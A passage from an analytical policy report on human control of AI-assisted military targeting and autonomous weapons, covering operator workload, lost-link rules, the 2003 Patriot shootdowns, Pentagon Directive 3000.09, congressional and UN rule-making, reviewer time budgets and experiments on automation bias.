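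Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to decide which robot gets attention next. The software can show each robot in turn, which is simple but may leave an urgent problem waiting. It can let the operator choose, which takes longer as the number of robots grows. It can also pick the robot that seems to need help most, but the result depends on how it measures need. They compare the last method to a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, which in a windstorm will often be one pointed at trees.

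Even an accurate fan-out figure would not show how many strikes a person can responsibly approve. The formula measures the time needed to keep a machine performing above a chosen threshold. Putting a drone back on its route may take a minute, but checking whether a family is inside a warehouse could take an hour.

#### Giving one order to a group

An operator can control many more machines by commanding them in groups instead of individually. The OFFSET programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested swarms of air and ground robots at urban training sites. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes one team's system, which was designed to let a single operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. The team's fleet for the final exercise had 183 vehicles (139 drones and 44 ground robots). Launch space can also limit the size of a swarm, so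 the team had to work out how to launch that many vehicles from a small area without congestion.

If one operator had to give each of the 183 vehicles a minute of attention in turn, each vehicle would have to work alone for just over three hours between interactions. A swarm avoids this by turning one order into tasks for many machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, which used objectives set for the whole mission. One of its field experiments tested whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres.

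*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that group commands were necessary at large scale but reduced the operator's ability to observe and direct individual machines. That loss may be acceptable when fifty drones are mapping streets, but it is much harder to accept if one of them is armed and has just classified a harvester as a launcher.

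### When the link fails

All these calculations assume that the operator can reach the machines. Because hills, damaged equipment or enemy jamming can cut the link, someone has to decide in advance what each machine will do when it loses contact.

| Response | Where it makes sense | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot on a quiet road, or a drone that can hover | The machine blocks the road, runs out of power or falls into enemy hands |
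| Return | A reusable drone with enough fuel | The enemy can end the mission by jamming it, and may follow the drone to its base |
| Continue within set bounds | A camera flight over a fixed area for a fixed time | The situation changes and nobody can tell the machine |
| Act alone | A defence against an attack too fast for messages | The software picks the wrong target and nobody can stop it |

"Continue within set bounds" means finishing the task a person gave, within limits on area, time and permitted actions. "Act alone" means the software may also choose new tasks or targets. For an armed machine, this puts the human out of the loop and raises legal and policy questions.

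The choice partly depends on the machine. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle but not hover, and a drone built to explode on its target may have no way to land. Designers can also combine responses, so the drone over the warehouse might keep filming for ten minutes after losing contact and then fly home. This is a sensible default for reconnaissance because the drone can continue its mission through a brief fault but still returns if the fault lasts.

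An enemy with a jammer can choose when an armed machine's lost-link behaviour begins. If drones become freer to attack when they lose contact, jamming them near a town could endanger its residents. A safer rule is that losing the link never gives a machine new permissions.

Approvals also need an expiry time. Lattice can retry delivering a task to a drone with a patchy connection. This is useful for an order to take photographs, but a strike order that a commander approved at noon might reach the drone at 12:20, when the target truck has gone and children are playing in the yard. Developers can limit when Lattice delivers a task and when the agent carries it out. For a strike, those limits should expire before the evidence is likely to be out of date.

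### The Patriot shootings of 2003

People, like machines, can lose contact. A well-documented example comes from the Patriot, a US air defence system and an early case of supervised automation, in which software does most of the work while people watch and can intervene. The Patriot's computer tracks objects in the air, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. Depending on the mode, either the crew orders each launch or the system fires unless the crew stops it.

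On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A British military inquiry found several causes. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were too broad for Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, so its crew had little information about the wider airspace. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system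 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The next day, a US F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired at what turned out to be a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed to weak identification of friendly aircraft, poor information sharing between units and largely automatic operation. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriots were defending. There were more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, so real threats were very rare.

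The Patriots also engaged real missiles, and a slower response might have led to deaths on the ground. But having a person at the controls did not save the Tornado, because the aircraft had been mislabelled and the Patriot crew had a minute to judge the label, with almost no independent evidence.

### Counter-drone defence and a new command

Defending against drones creates a similar problem with far more targets. In 2025 the US Army selected Lattice to provide fire control software for counter-drone defence. This software follows a target, assigns a weapon to it and works out where to aim. If 20 drones reach a base within two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only eight in that time. To handle the rest, the base needs more operators, a way to approve several shots at once, or permission for the software to fire by itself.

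The case for automatic fire is stronger here than in the search for the launcher, because the targets are usually unmanned and a delay can kill people on the base. But the system could fire at something else, such as a medical helicopter. A base can reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only in closed airspace and only at objects too small to carry a person. Debris can still fall on people, so the base also has to consider the area below.

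The Pentagon is also reorganising to field many more autonomous machines. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply robotic and autonomous systems to the whole US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* links the decision to a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheap autonomous ones. In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties.

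A memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a command of this kind. If it does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers "as necessary", according to the memo.

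The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used against them. The mission does not cover how people will supervise these systems. The memo did set a deadline of 4 December for directing the armed services on career fields for robotics. Those career fields will influence how the services train the people in charge of the machines, including whether they learn when to distrust a label on the screen.

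## Deciding where a person must approve

A command platform can pause for a person's approval at several steps, and the buyer has to specify which ones. "A human approves every strike" is too vague for a contract, because the person might be approving a name on a list, the label assigned to a vehicle, the choice of a bomb or its release. Each of these decisions needs different evidence.

### Five possible approval points

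| Approval point | What the person decides | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a person or site to the target list | Whether an attack would be lawful and wise | A commander accepts that the warehouse is a military objective while it shelters the launcher |
| Confirming identity | Whether the object in view is the one on the list | An analyst checks that the truck is not a combine harvester |
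| Choosing the weapon | How to attack, and how much civilian harm to expect | A commander picks a small bomb because a family lives next door |
| Releasing the weapon | Whether to go ahead now | A pilot sees children in the yard and holds fire |
| Setting limits for a machine | Where, for how long and against what a machine may act without asking again | An officer lets a drone attack launchers on one road for an hour |

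If a military keeps only the approval at weapon release, the pilot receives coordinates, a label and a weapon that somebody else chose. This check is worth keeping because the pilot can still notice children near the target. But the pilot cannot tell whether the label came from one blurred image, or whether the target's death would wreck secret ceasefire talks. To refuse, the pilot would also have to overrule everyone who handled the target earlier, possibly with little fuel left.

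Removing the approval at weapon release creates the opposite problem, because a warehouse added to the target list in spring may be sheltering families by autumn.

A military could also rely only on limits on where and when a drone may attack, without a person approving each target. In an invented example, an officer allows a drone to attack rocket launchers anywhere in a farming district for two hours. If 50 large farm vehicles cross the district each hour and the software mistakes 1 percent of them for launchers, the officer should expect about one wrongful attack (50 × 2 × 0.01). Confining the drone to a road that carries five such vehicles an hour cuts the figure to 0.1, and halving the time as well cuts it to 0.05. Limits can therefore be a real form of control, but only if somebody has measured the traffic and the error rate. Even then, nobody looks at the individual vehicle before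 the drone fires.

For a planned strike on a building or a person, a platform should require separate approvals for adding the target to the list, confirming its identity and releasing the weapon, since each approval can catch mistakes the others would miss. Weapon choice is easier to automate, as long as the person who approves the strike still sees the estimate of civilian harm.

### What "meaningful human control" means

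The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The idea is that a person must have enough knowledge, time and power to determine each use of force. An officer who confirms a target in 20 seconds has the power to refuse but little time or knowledge. By this standard, a human in the loop may have no real control, while a commander who sets tight limits after careful study may have a good deal of it.

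The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, described as a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, which is useful when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. But a buyer cannot test a design against the word, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving its meaning unclear when the policy was revised that year. "Meaningful" is also untestable until somebody states how much time and knowledge is enough.

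Decision-support systems complicate both phrases. Wood and colleagues list several objections to them, including framing effects, in which the way software presents a choice changes what people decide. An extra approval point ensures that a person considers each target, but it doesn't change how the software presents the choice.

### Competing views of where control belongs

#### Approving every strike

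Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that humans should make the final decision to use force and that AI is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons". Bloomberg reported his position in June 2026 in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, syndicated by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but did not define which decisions are critical. The official also said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

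A platform built on this view holds each strike until an authorised person consents, and never treats a lack of response as consent. That person may notice something the programmers did not foresee, and an investigator later knows whom to question.

The main objection to requiring a person's approval is the number of decisions involved. At 340 strikes a day, approval can become a formality, and a base under attack by 20 drones may not have time for it. Amodei's argument also depends on the present state of the technology, so it would weaken as the software improved. A permanent rule would need a further argument, for example that only a person can be answerable for a death.

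#### Deciding in advance

Commanders have long used weapons that complete an attack without further human input. War on the Rocks points out that a fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a human has already made, and that automated air defences act within narrow limits a human has set. American and British policy both allow commanders to exercise some of their judgement by deciding or setting limits beforehand.

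The best argument for having a person approve the order, rather than each attack, is that an officer writing an order may have hours to decide and a lawyer to consult, whereas an operator watching a screen may have only seconds. In a system designed this way, the officer sets the area, the duration, the permitted target types and perhaps a maximum number of attacks, and the machine cannot extend these limits.

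Critics reply that circumstances change after the officer signs, for example when families return to a village or enemy soldiers start to surrender. Limits set in advance are therefore safest when they cover a short period and a place with few civilians, such as an hour over open sea rather than a week over a town.

#### Sharing control across an organisation

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that the debate focuses too much on the operator at the end of the process. Many people shape a strike earlier, by writing the rules of engagement, keeping the no-strike list or estimating civilian harm. Pilots have never personally verified all the intelligence behind a target, so requiring one person to have complete knowledge would also rule out many ordinary air strikes.

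This view favours several approval points, held by people with different jobs. British doctrine already takes this approach, with separate legal and policy advisers.

Each reviewer may assume that somebody else has checked. Airwars' fictional analyst made that mistake, and a shared platform makes it easier to repeat. If the lawyer, the analyst and the commander all read the same wrong record, their three approvals are little better than one. Each reviewer needs access to the original evidence, and at least one should be assigned to look for reasons not to strike.

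#### Speed as a military necessity

Others argue that waiting for people will lose wars, as Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS do in *Defining Autonomy*. A strike with one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. Software could reduce that crew and let the drone continue if jamming cut its radio link. Bondar and Mande also argue that the United States cannot learn as fast as Russia by deliberating, and should start experimenting in its own exercises.

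Bondar and Mande want evaluators to study how the systems fail as the military expands their autonomy, which makes their proposal more careful than a simple call to remove people. But they are inconsistent about Russia's progress. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, although Russia has come closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A military should want firmer evidence that an enemy has given up a safeguard before it does the same in response.

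War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces must match their adversaries' capabilities, but argues that restraint holds alliances together and keeps public support. It favours redesigning oversight to work faster, which would probably mean trusting the technology more than governments do now.

How quickly a decision is needed also depends on the target. An incoming missile leaves seconds to decide, a parked launcher may leave hours, and an arms factory will still be there next month. The urgency of missile defence therefore does not justify skipping checks before striking a factory.

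#### Banning some systems

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants them banned. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

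There is a good practical reason to treat people differently from equipment. The law protects a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor may not recognise either condition. A platform that followed the ICRC's approach would have no setting that let a machine choose a person as a target.

Opponents of a ban reply that existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, and that a more precise weapon might spare civilians. They can also argue that a ban would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a prohibited one. This serious difficulty applies equally to any rule requiring human approval, since an update could remove the approval step too.

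### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

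The directive also sets some firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Testing must include an enemy who adapts and takes realistic countermeasures.

#### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

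Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

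A drone acts as a semi-autonomous weapon if an officer orders it to destroy the truck now parked in the warehouse, and as an autonomous one if the officer orders it to destroy any launcher of a given model in the district.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise selected targets and decide when to fire. The operator must keep control over which targets are selected, but the definition sets no minimum time or evidence for that decision, so a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator accepts everything the software proposes.

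#### Senior reviews and exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the targets or the setting requires a new review.

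The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this process:

| Exempt weapon | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously |
| Defence of a base or vehicle with people in it | An operator supervises, and the weapon selects only equipment as targets, to stop a sudden or massed attack |
| Defence of deployed drones or uncrewed vessels | An operator supervises, and the weapon selects only equipment as targets |
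| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon, such as a jammer | It acts only against equipment |

These exemptions are sensible in outline. A ship's crew should not need a new committee decision to shoot down missiles, and the defensive exemptions apply only to weapons used against equipment, so they do not cover a weapon that selects people as targets. Exempt weapons must still allow for human judgement and pass ordinary legal reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the basic rule on human judgement.

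The policy binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Outsiders also struggle to judge how strictly the department applies it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

#### Does it cover decision-support systems?

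The claim that decision-support systems fall outside the directive is largely correct, at least for software that only makes recommendations. The directive expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a weapon system as weapons together with the equipment, people and services needed to use them. A program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen is hard to fit into that definition, so the Maven Smart System probably needs no senior review as long as people choose from its lists.

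But the exclusion depends on how a force connects the software. The directive clearly covers targeting functions inside a weapon system, including software that alerts an operator to possible targets. The same detection program could therefore be covered on an armed drone and excluded at headquarters. If a platform selected targets and sent them to a missile battery with no operator choosing among them, the platform and battery together would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Changing one approval setting might be enough to bring them under that definition.

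There may be nobody responsible for reviewing the decision that a platform's software is not a weapon. The directive requires a written record when officials decide that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but it has no equivalent rule for when they decide that software is not a weapon. An auditor should ask for that decision in writing, and ask who must revisit it when the platform gains a new connection.

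Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close the loophole for a fully automated chain, but it would not cover a platform whose operator approves each strike after a glance, because a person would still have intervened. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

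The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons, but leaves AI elsewhere in the targeting cycle to other rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* understates the directive's scope when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI.

#### Whether it changed in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that.

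No new version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force. The order does not require publication, and the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine this year without releasing the new version. A legislator or buyer should ask the department which version applies.

### The presidential order and the new targeting doctrine

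Trump's order goes well beyond the directive by telling the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to its use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption, and the order's criticism of "undue bureaucracy" supports that interpretation.

The order requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for meeting their obligations. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so having a human on the loop could satisfy the requirement. The published text does not require a person to approve each strike, and the order provides for a classified annex.

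The unreleased targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April, also anticipates a smaller human role. Bloomberg reports that it describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions later ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Because the passage is about the future, it does not contradict the Pentagon's assurance that people make the decisions today, but it suggests that the assurance describes current practice rather than a permanent limit.

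The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not supply them. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could make strikes safer. For example, software might compare a proposed target with public maps and flag a discrepancy for a person to examine. This check would be a valuable addition to target-list approval because it would draw on a source outside the military's records.

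### Human control in the defence bill

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law through the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force.

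The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that they receive enough data to monitor it. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the senior review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer remove it by issuing a new directive. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

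These clauses would give an auditor much more to check than the word "appropriate" does. They would put a human on the loop, supervising the system and able to interrupt it, but would not require a person to approve every strike. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. How far the clauses would apply to a platform such as Maven will depend on which systems the final text covers.

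The House version is weaker. It requires the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail for the Pentagon to decide.

Congress still had to reconcile the two versions when it returned after the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, and Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January, members will have to start again. Starting again might help the Senate's approach, because its clauses largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee.

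### NATO, Britain and China

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for clear human responsibility and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not specify where a person must approve an action, so two allies can follow them while using very different designs. In a coalition that shares one platform, an officer from a country that requires a person to approve every strike might receive a target from a country that does not.

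Britain's 2022 policy is more specific. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that this may be live supervision or limits set beforehand. The government also said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In practice the British position is close to the American one, because "context-appropriate" leaves nearly as much room for judgement as "appropriate".

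China has supported a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, adding a working off switch would take it outside the ban. The paper would allow highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control and can be suspended by a person at any time. The paper's language is stricter than US language, but it could permit many of the same systems.

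All three positions focus more on weapons than on the software that proposes targets, so a government could comply with any of them and still give its officers 20 seconds to review each person the software proposes.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

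At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, attributes the final breakdown, after an all-night session, to Russia.

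The conference settled for a compromise early on 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" by consensus and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The result is progress, because governments have moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text. But the countries that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block a strong text in 2028. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Willing states could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could set stricter terms, but the main military powers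 might not join. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties.

Even a strong treaty might not cover a command platform. Negotiators are focused on weapons that select and attack targets, whereas a platform such as Maven presents the targets it selects to a person. Under most rules now in force or under discussion, that person's approval keeps the software out of the more strictly regulated category.

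## Giving reviewers a real chance to say no

A person's approval carries a lot of legal weight, but it protects nobody if that person had no practical way to refuse.

Witnesses made this argument in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot write legislation. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that in many cases the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

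Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster targeting cycle makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted more attention paid to how a system fails and less to how autonomous it is. He pointed out that a small change in a statistical system's input can produce a very different output, so a reviewer can't assume that software that was right about one truck will be right about a similar one. Chapa called for more AI education across the military, with specialised training for people who work on targeting.

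### What a reviewer needs

An approval works as a check only if the reviewer has time, independent information, competence, the authority to refuse and no reason to fear punishment for refusing. In the warehouse case, the analyst who confirms the truck's identity needs time to study the drone video and ask the crew for another angle. The analyst also needs evidence besides the record behind the software's label, and must know enough about launchers, farm machinery and the detector's weaknesses to notice a mistake. A refusal should stop the strike unless a named senior officer overrules it and records why.

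Staff can learn that refusing is penalised, even though few armies would put that in writing. An officer who approves 200 targets in a shift may look more productive than one who approves 80. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, the atmosphere in a command and how it evaluates people determine whether staff treat judgement as a duty or as something that slows them down. Commanders should therefore work out how many refusals to expect. In the earlier example, 198 of the detector's 293 alerts were false, so a careful reviewer would have rejected about two-thirds of the alerts. A commander who treated those rejections as delays would discourage accurate work.

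Uncertainty about who will be blamed can also push reviewers towards approval. An officer who refuses a strike may have to explain why a launcher escaped, but one who approves a mistaken strike can blame the software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that people will take less care to avoid mistakes if they can blame a machine. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, finds that the country's targeting doctrine does not yet settle what standard applies to a soldier who acts on an AI recommendation. A military should settle this before it fields a platform, so that reviewers know what they must check.

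### A time budget

Suppose a headquarters has 20 people to review 1,000 proposed targets in 24 hours. The staffing figure is invented, but the number of targets is close to the US total for the first day of the Iran war.

If nobody rests, the 20 people have 28,800 minutes in 24 hours (20 × 24 × 60), or 28.8 minutes for each target. With half of them on shift at any time, that falls to 14.4 minutes. If the work has three stages, such as confirming identity, checking the law and giving final approval, each stage gets 4.8 minutes. In that time a reviewer has to open the nomination, find the original image, check its date and record a decision, and one call to the drone crew could take all 4.8 minutes.

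The same arithmetic can show how many people a careful review would need. If each of the three stages needs 30 minutes, a target takes 90 minutes. The 20 people, still working in two shifts, could review 160 targets a day. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 125 people.

Some targets need less than 90 minutes of review. A tank firing from an open field is much easier to judge than a house, and staff may have reviewed many fixed targets before a war begins. A headquarters can shift time from easy cases to hard ones, but somebody has to sort them. A detector's confidence score is a poor way to do this because it does not account for who else may be nearby.

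Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that software could ideally handle technical details and leave people more time for larger choices, including compliance with the law of war. This is plausible only if the military lets reviewers keep the time saved instead of cutting their number or sending them more targets.

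### Two reviewers and one record

A second review adds little if it shares the first one's source of error. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, only 1 percent will get past both when their misses are independent, but nearly 10 percent will when both rely on the same faulty record.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If half of each reviewer's misses come from faults in the shared record and the other half are independent, about 5.3 percent of mistaken nominations will get past both reviewers, compared with 1 percent if all their misses were independent.

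A second reviewer is most useful when they see different evidence from the first, such as the original intercept, an image from another sensor or a public map of the district. The platform should also hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has recorded their own.

### Where the "20 people" claim comes from

The best-known claim about the Maven Smart System is that about 20 members of the 18th Airborne Corps in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched a 2003 cell supported by more than 2,000 people. This suggests that a military needs far fewer people.

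The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of how the military developed the system. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. Participants in the Scarlet Dragon exercises practised the whole process: finding possible targets, narrowing them down to the lawful ones, assigning weapons and firing. They began with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets.

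Probasco writes that the corps showed it could "match the performance" of the 2003 cell, but does not define performance or give a source for the comparison. General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by targeting efficiency, so the comparison was probably about speed or volume. The study gives no rate of mistaken identifications and no average review time. Practice targets also can't show how well a small team would protect real civilians or how its judgement would hold up after weeks of war.

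The two staff numbers may not cover the same kinds of work either. The smaller figure is for people in the targeting cell, while the larger one is for staff who supported the 2003 cell. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven for the exercises, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers, so some of the work had moved to people outside the cell.

Later accounts made the claim sound more precise. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* changed matching performance to managing "the same workload". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says that 20 people accomplished what had required 2,000. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further and reports that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. That factor is the ratio between the two staff numbers, and the original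 study doesn't support the claim about time or the one about accuracy. CSIS repeats the original comparison and adds that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but gives no data on rigour.

The exercises are therefore not evidence that 20 people can properly review as many targets as a war would produce, even if the saving in labour was large. The Army also hoped that units using the system would eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, 20 people working without a break would have 72 seconds per decision, or 24 seconds for each of three stages. That is close to the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

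Encouragingly, the study also describes soldiers who noticed that changes in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy fall. These users had the knowledge to recognise a problem and permission to act on it. A military should try to preserve both as the number of users grows.

### What experiments show about trust in AI advice

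Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice from the software, such as when a harvester is mislabelled as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, such as by not checking for a school.

Trusting software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A good platform should therefore help reviewers tell good advice from bad, since making them more suspicious of all advice would lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

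#### Identifying aircraft

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants each saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each one was friendly or hostile. After most answers, they received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

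Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the cases where they received advice. The rate after AI advice depended on how familiar they were with AI, measured by whether they had heard or read about it. The estimated chance of switching was 19 percent for the least familiar, peaked at 29 percent for people with a little knowledge, and was 22 percent for the most familiar. This is a reason to be wary of giving reviewers only a short introduction to AI, although hearing about a technology is not the same as being trained in it.

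Participants with more confidence in their own ability also switched less often. Those who got every practice question right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. But switching is not always automation bias, because a person who corrects a mistake on good advice has used the software well.

Kahn and colleagues dealt with this problem by separating good advice from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

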